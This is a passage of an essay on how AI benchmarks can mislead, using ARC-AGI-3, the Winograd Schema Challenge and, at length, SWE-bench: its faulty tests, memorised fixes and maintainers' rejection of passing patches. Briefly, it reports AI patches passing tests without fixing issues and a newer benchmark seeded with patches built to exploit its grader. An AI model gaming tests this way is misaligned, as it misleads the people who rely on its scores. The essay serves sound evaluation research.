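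Marcus (2026) made a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on the day the earlier model's results came out. He called the results impressive but denied that they were proof of AGI, "despite the name of the task", and predicted trouble with open-ended work. Mowshowitz (2026) gives some anecdotal support for this in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finding that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wanted it to do. This is one commentator's opinion of a newly released model. If he is right, a model can be excellent at discovering the goal of a puzzle game but bad at discovering what its user wants, although a designer might call both abilities "goal-setting".

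Far more people see a benchmark's name than read the definition, so an ambitious name can mislead even if designers chose it to be short or to describe what a research programme hopes to achieve. A designer can test a name by writing the headline that a perfect score would produce and then replacing the name with a description of the items. "AI gets full marks on general intelligence test" would become "AI gets full marks on puzzle games with unstated rules". If the two headlines would leave readers with very different beliefs, the name is too broad.

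### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2012 as an alternative to the Turing test. In a typical item, a program reads that the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, and must say what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. People find this easy because they know how objects fit into containers. The designers tried to choose sentences that a program couldn't solve using statistics about which words occur together.

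"The Winograd Schema Challenge" discusses the claim that anything that could correctly answer a series of its questions is very probably thinking, in the full sense in which people think. It makes only the weaker claim that such a system would be behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in a person.

For several years the Winograd Schema Challenge seemed as hard as its designers had hoped. The best entry in a 2016 competition got about 58% right, when guessing would get roughly half. But by 2019, language models trained on similar puzzles were scoring above 90%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and others, accepts that the models had beaten the test but not that they had acquired human common sense.

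There were good reasons for caution. Trichelair and colleagues had found in 2018 that about 13.5% of the items could be answered from word associations alone. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs more often than trees, so a program can choose the roof without understanding the accident. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues showed that models did considerably worse when they had to get both versions of a sentence right to earn credit. This scoring rule is better because a model that always chooses the trophy gets half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs.

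None of this proves that the models lacked common sense. Word associations in 13.5% of the items can't explain a score of 90%. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain it either. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored about 88% without special practice. Its developers found that 45% of the items might have been in its training data, but its accuracy on the remaining items was only slightly lower. The fairest conclusion is that the challenge can't distinguish a model with common sense from one that has learned a great deal about how people use words.

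### Moving the goalposts

Enthusiasts often complain that sceptics set a test, watch a machine pass it and then say that the test never mattered. Chess is the usual example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, few people thought that it was generally intelligent.

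Sometimes this is a reasonable change of mind. Suppose someone thinks that there is a 20% chance that a certain model has common sense. They expect a model with common sense to pass the Winograd challenge 90% of the time, and a model without it to pass 5% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it has common sense becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82

They then learn that statistical methods work much better on these sentences than anyone had thought, so a model without common sense would pass 60% of the time. Replacing 0.05 with 0.6 lowers the probability to about 0.27. They still count success as evidence in the model's favour, but much weaker evidence than before.

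The same discovery also weakens the evidence from failure. Under the original assumptions, a failed test would have reduced the probability from 20% to under 3%, but under the revised ones the probability would fall only to about 6%. So a sceptic who dismisses the Winograd challenge after models pass it should also stop citing earlier models' failures as strong evidence that they lacked common sense. It is fair to accuse someone of moving the goalposts when they revise how much a pass counts or how much a failure counts but not both, or when they revise either without pointing to a shortcut or another new fact about the test.

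Bowman (2022) warns in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers who want to resist hype often understate what models can do. In one of his examples, Jia and Liang (2017) added distracting sentences to SQuAD's passages, and the average score of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. Years later, researchers were still citing this result as a fact about language models in general, although Jia and Liang had tested none of the much better later models. Bowman argues that such claims make researchers less credible when they warn about real harms, and leave people unprepared for more capable systems.

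A failure needs as much interpretation as a success. A low score can come from a bad harness, as OpenAI suspected with ARC-AGI-3, or from ambiguous questions, such as those created by most of GSM-Symbolic's added clauses. Anyone who concludes from a low score that a model lacks a capability has to rule these out. They should also say which model they tested and when, because a claim about what "language models" can't do may be false within months.

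Bowman's warning is compatible with that of Raji and colleagues. A person can deny that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows general intelligence and still accept that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at working out the rules of unfamiliar games. It would be a mistake to reject this narrower conclusion because someone else has overstated what the score shows.

According to Faisal, ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to test whether models can create new ideas. ARC Prize is less open to the charge of moving the goalposts than it might seem, because it has always said that its benchmarks must advance as AI does, and it accepts that models have beaten the earlier ones. It could still make its position clearer by saying what result, on any test, would persuade it that no gap remained.

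### Stating the conclusion beforehand

Subramonian and colleagues want designers to say what anyone could conclude if a model did exceptionally well. It is best to do this before any model has been tested, because once the scores are known, a developer is tempted to choose the most flattering conclusion they seem to support, and a critic is tempted to find reasons why they support none.

Writing the conclusion down early also lets the designer check whether the benchmark can support it before paying anyone to write problems. Suppose the designer plans to say that a model can check maths homework if it scores at least 95% on 500 problems and no more than two points lower on 500 new ones written by teachers. If the model really solves 95% of both kinds, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, which is too large for a two-point rule. Reducing the margin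 to one point would take about 3,650 problems in each set.

A useful statement of what a high score shows would specify the claim, the score that would support it and the test conditions, including the harness. It would also specify the most likely way to score well without the capability, and the result that would reveal this. The homework checker, for example, might score well by accepting any answer with neat working. The designer could include neat solutions with wrong answers and say in advance that a model fails if it accepts more than a few of them, whatever its total score.

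"The Winograd Schema Challenge" stated beforehand what a high score would show, but models' success still didn't settle the matter. Its designers could not foresee how much a program would learn from enormous amounts of text. But they had written that the sentences were meant to resist statistical methods, so other researchers knew which assumption to test and could explain exactly why they no longer trusted the conclusion.

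Salaudeen and colleagues also allow people to start with an existing score and ask what claims it supports. This is often unavoidable, because most people who use a benchmark didn't build it. It also helps researchers notice things that no designer anticipated. The danger is that someone will search through many possible claims until one fits the score, so a claim found this way should count as a hypothesis until it has passed a test on new items or new models.

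## The questions applied to SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems that users have reported in real software. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, and the best model tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) puts the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version that OpenAI produced, at 80.9% in February 2026. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that version in the same announcement.

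### How an item is built and scored

Many software projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can report a problem by opening an "issue". To fix the problem, a developer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. Pull requests often include tests, short programs that check whether the software now behaves as it should.

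Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and dropped the pull request if the software wouldn't run or no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294.

The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the human fix. It has to write a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove, without seeing the tests. A program applies the patch and runs the tests that the human fix turned from failing to passing, to check that the problem is fixed. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the human fix, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model earns the point only if all the tests pass. The median item has one test of the first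 kind and 51 of the second.

One item comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user reported that Sphinx formatted a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for such tasks, found the right function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on. The human fix checks the setting first. One test generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text, so SWE-Llama's patch failed and the item counted as unresolved. This verdict was right because the patch would have changed the documentation of everyone who left the setting off.

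### Which part of software engineering it covers

Jimenez and colleagues wrote that the benchmark requires skills that experienced software engineers have but earlier coding benchmarks seldom tested. A model has to find the few lines that matter in codebases that average 438,000 lines, and may have to coordinate changes across several files. This description fairly explains why the items are hard, but leaves out how much of an engineer's job consists of such work.

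Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined the 500 items of the cleaned-up version:

| Feature | What the items contain |
|---|---|
| Language | Python only |
| Projects | Nearly half the items come from Django, a framework for building websites, and over 80% from five projects |
| Type of work | 87% bug fixes, 9% new features, 4% reorganising existing code |
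| Estimated time for an engineer | 39% under 15 minutes, 52% between 15 minutes and an hour, only three items over four hours |
| Age | Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier |

The time estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" items, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But four items are too few to establish much, and the engineers may not have known the code, which would have slowed them down.

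SWE-bench doesn't test designing a system, deciding what a vague request means, or working in code that the public has never seen. These omissions were unintended. The filters favoured small bugs because a pull request that resolves one issue and comes with its own tests is usually small and self-contained. Later cleaning removed items with unclear descriptions, which made the benchmark fairer to models but less like engineers' work, since engineers often have to work out what an unclear description means.

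The score also depends on the harness. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) notes that GPT-4's results on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 items, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% with different harnesses. The set of items can vary too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of independent results, uses only the 484 items that Epoch could validate on its own computers.

### Do the tests accept the right patches?

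Some of the original items were close to impossible. In one, a user of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. An engineer could reasonably make the setting work or remove it. The maintainers decided to phase it out, and the test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words they chose while discussing the fix. The model can't see that discussion or the test.

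A looser test could accept other wordings of the warning, but it would still be unclear whether the task of "resolving" an issue means doing what the user seems to want or what the maintainers eventually decided.

OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the items, with three reviewing each item. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded an item if any of its three reviewers gave it a 2 or a 3. At least one reviewer flagged the description in 38.3% of the items and the tests in 61.1%. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the items, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 16% on the original benchmark.

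The discarded share overstates how bad the original benchmark was, because one mistaken developer was enough to remove a good item. Suppose each of the three developers wrongly flags one good item in ten, independently of the others. Together they would remove 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the good items. OpenAI accepted such losses to get a cleaner set.

The set still wasn't clean. For its 2026 audit, OpenAI took the 138 items that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

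- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution needn't share. One item, from a program that checks Python code, asks for a diagram to include certain information. The tests look for a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out items of exactly this kind.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't ask for. The human fix for one mathematical function dealt with three issues, and the model sees only one of them.
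- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes about 82 faulty items, or 16% of the 500, even if the items o3 solved reliably were all sound. A model that had never seen the fixes would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%. A score well above that would be reason to suspect that the model had seen them.

Brand and Denain earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the items were faulty. They read 40 of the issues that none of five leading systems had solved, judged 14 of them invalid and extrapolated. OpenAI's figure deserves more weight because OpenAI used more reviewers and checked more items, but part of the gap may come from different standards for calling an item faulty. Brand and Denain counted one item as faulty because the issue describes a problem with negative hours and the tests also check negative minutes. Some engineers would say that any competent fix handles both.

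OpenAI's audit started from failures, so it was unlikely to find wrong patches that pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a charting library. A function that fits a curve to two columns of paired numbers failed when some numbers were missing. The right fix is to drop every row with a missing number, but one AI system's patch removed the missing numbers from each column separately. If the third row lacks its first number and the seventh row lacks its second, the columns end up the same length, but the numbers from the third row to the seventh are paired wrongly and the curve is wrong. The patch passed because every row with a missing number in the test data was missing both.

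According to earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite, AI systems passed about 5% of the Verified items without fixing the issue. This inflated scores by only 2.3% but affected many leaderboard positions, presumably because many of the systems had nearly the same score. Zhu and colleagues put the share of positions affected at 24% in one passage and 40.9% in another.

### Memorised and retrievable fixes

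Every fix in SWE-bench was public before the benchmark existed, so a model may have memorized it during training. An agent with access to the web, or to later versions of the project, might also find it.

Both can raise a score without showing that the model could fix a new bug. Suppose model A can solve 70% of the items without recalling a fix and has memorized the fixes for a fifth of the rest. It scores 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 76%. Model B solves 72% and has memorized no fixes. A ranks higher on the benchmark, but B would do better on bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

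Jimenez and colleagues looked for this effect in 2023 by comparing issues from before and after the start of that year. When given the files that needed editing, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older issues and 4.23% of the newer ones. The researchers took the small difference as a promising sign that models weren't cheating. But 4.23% of the newer issues is only about ten, and the result provides no evidence about models trained later.

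By 2026 the evidence suggested the opposite. OpenAI found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the human fix or other specific details for some items, though it doesn't say how many. Its GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 items that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting that the issue doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced it. Knowing a framework well is a legitimate advantage, but an engineer working on the issue at the time couldn't have known about a later version.

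These 31 items are worth about six points. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by six points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memorization could explain an improvement of that size, but nobody has shown that these items account for the rise.

SWE-bench is meant to measure how well a model fixes bugs that no one has fixed yet. The harness should therefore make it impossible to look up the fix, even though a sensible engineer would check for an existing one.

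### What later benchmarks define differently

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer but come from the history of existing projects, much as before. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit then found about 30% of the tasks broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to define success in general. If so, harder tasks from the same source will have the same fault.

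Other designers have taken their tasks from a different source. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) uses 100 new tasks that practising engineers wrote across 87 projects and 11 languages. The median description has 148 words and the median reference solution changes 471 lines, whereas most fixes in SWE-bench Verified change fewer than 20. A patch can earn partial credit, but it must also pass checks for things a maintainer would refuse to merge. Nearly half the tasks come with extra patches that the grader has to classify correctly, including lazy ones and ones designed to exploit it. A patch like the one for seaborn could be one of these. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 46.5%.

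Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on private code that companies use for work such as billing and tax. Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The reversal may mean the two benchmarks test different abilities, but it is weak evidence because Real-SWE has only ten tasks and the harnesses differ.

Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, has a different policy on tests. In *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, Bercovich tells contributors to check the outcome rather than how the agent reached it, to accept other correct solutions, and to read failed attempts to find out whether the task was at fault. The SWE-bench item that checks for "get_annotation" would break the rule about checking the outcome.

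By late 2026 some developers had stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), the November announcement of a new coding model, compares eight models on five coding benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified isn't among them. The top model isn't the same on all five. GPT-6.2 Sol comes first on ProgramBench, with 66.0%, and last on SWE-Atlas QA, with 61.3%. Kendall's τ between the rankings on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas QA is only about 0.1, so one ranking hardly helps to predict the other. The comparison covers only eight models, and Cognition chose the benchmarks, but a buyer of a coding model evidently has to decide what kind of coding matters.

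### Would maintainers merge the patches?

Readers may conclude from a headline score of 80% that a model can deal with 80% of a project's issues. Four active maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, tested this in a study published in March 2026. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 items of SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

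The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged them all. Some rejections of AI patches must therefore reflect differences between maintainers. To allow for this, the study divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the software or didn't fix the problem at all, which the tests should have caught.

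The 24-point gap is less certain than the published margins suggest, because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human fixes, the true figure could easily be 55% or 81%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would then have an adjusted rate of 62% or 42%. The main result doesn't depend on the adjustment, though, since the gap is wider without it.

The study shows that a patch can pass the tests without being ready to merge, and a project that wants to save its maintainers' time needs patches that are ready to merge. It doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. They also weren't told to satisfy a maintainer, and a better prompt might have fixed many of the style problems.

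The maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 items, and found a valid patch for only one of the items. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct solutions, but OpenAI chose items that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are likely to be more common. The sample of 27 items is also too small to rule out a rate several times higher.

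### Which faults the questions would have exposed

A designer who had answered the questions in 2023 could have foreseen most of these problems in outline, but not how large they were:

| Fault | What a designer could have known beforehand | What needed data |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow coverage | The language, the projects and the type of issue, by counting | Whether scores carry over to other code |
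| Tests that reject correct patches | That tests written for one fix may not suit another | Which items, which took model runs and engineers |
| Tests that accept wrong patches | That a project's tests don't cover every case | How often it happens, which took extra tests |
| Public fixes | That models could learn them | Whether particular models had |
| Patches that pass but aren't fit to merge | That the tests ignore style and readability | The size of the gap, which took maintainers |

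Jimenez and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They wrote that tests alone can't guarantee reliable code, and that models' patches are often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones. They also noted that their method could be used to collect issues newer than a model's training data, but as Brand and Denain point out, SWE-bench Verified stayed unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues offer a more detailed set of questions, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether a task can be solved if and only if the agent has the intended capability (task validity), whether a positive result really means success (outcome validity), and what the designers report. They gave SWE-bench Verified zero for measuring the quality of its tests objectively and zero for preventing contamination, where the worst problems later appeared. They gave it only 4 of the 13 points for reporting.

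But they gave it all ten points for task validity, including one for tasks being solvable, because each task came from a real issue with a real fix. The 2026 audit found that not all the tasks were solvable. A human fix shows that somebody could solve the problem after talking to the maintainers, but it doesn't show that anyone could pass the tests from the issue alone. Some of their other scores are odd too. They gave a point for verified tests while noting that the paper mentions no verification, and no point for efforts to correct flaws, although SWE-bench Verified exists because of such an effort. Filling in a checklist from a benchmark's documents can show people what its designers thought about, but they may have to run models to learn whether the items work.

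Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, raises a different problem with automatic graders. Researchers usually judge the reliability of grading by how much two graders agree, but a benchmark that scores with one fixed rule has no second grader, so its reliability can't be calculated this way. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. He picked the papers to illustrate various faults, so the share may differ in the field as a whole.

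Caban suggests that losses of validity multiply. If a benchmark keeps 70% of the "valid signal" when its designers create the tasks, 80% when they simulate the users and 75% when they grade the results, it keeps 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. He presents this as a heuristic, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure a percentage of valid signal. SWE-bench has no simulated users, so the second factor does not apply to it.

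The point about the missing second grader applies to SWE-bench. Its tests nearly always give the same patch the same verdict, and this consistency is easy to mistake for accuracy. The maintainers, acting as a second grader, often disagreed with the tests. They also disagreed with earlier maintainers on a third of the human fixes, so they aren't a perfect standard. In 2023, a designer could have arranged a small version of their review by asking a few maintainers to read 50 passing patches once models could produce that many.

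### What each view concludes

The main lesson for Subramonian and colleagues would be that "resolving an issue" has several meanings. It can mean satisfying the person who reported it, passing the tests that came with the historical fix, or producing a patch the maintainers would accept. Jimenez and colleagues stated clearly that they meant passing the tests, but readers can't tell this from the headline score. People also disagree about what help the issue text can fairly give a model. Some issues include a suggested fix, which one group of critics calls a leak, while Brand and Denain consider it a normal feature of bug reports. SWE-bench doesn't seem to have shut out other definitions of the task, since newer benchmarks use several of them and developers report scores on those benchmarks.

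Wallach and colleagues would ask which claim the scores support. In 2024 and 2025, a high score on SWE-bench Verified was reasonable evidence that a model, with its harness, could make small, well-described fixes in well-known Python projects. It was never good evidence of software engineering ability in general. For models that may have seen the fixes in training, a high score is now poor evidence even of that narrower ability, because nobody can tell how much of the score comes from memory.

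SWE-bench has been more useful to people who want only a ranking. While scores were climbing from 2% towards 75%, the gaps between generations of models were far larger than the error that faulty tests could introduce. That changed once the leading models were within a few points of one another. At a score of 80% on 500 items, chance gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and differences in how many fixes the models have memorised could add several more. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audits, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. Comparing the two scores would show whether the leading models keep their order once the known faulty items are removed, though any fixes they had memorised for the remaining items would still raise their scores.
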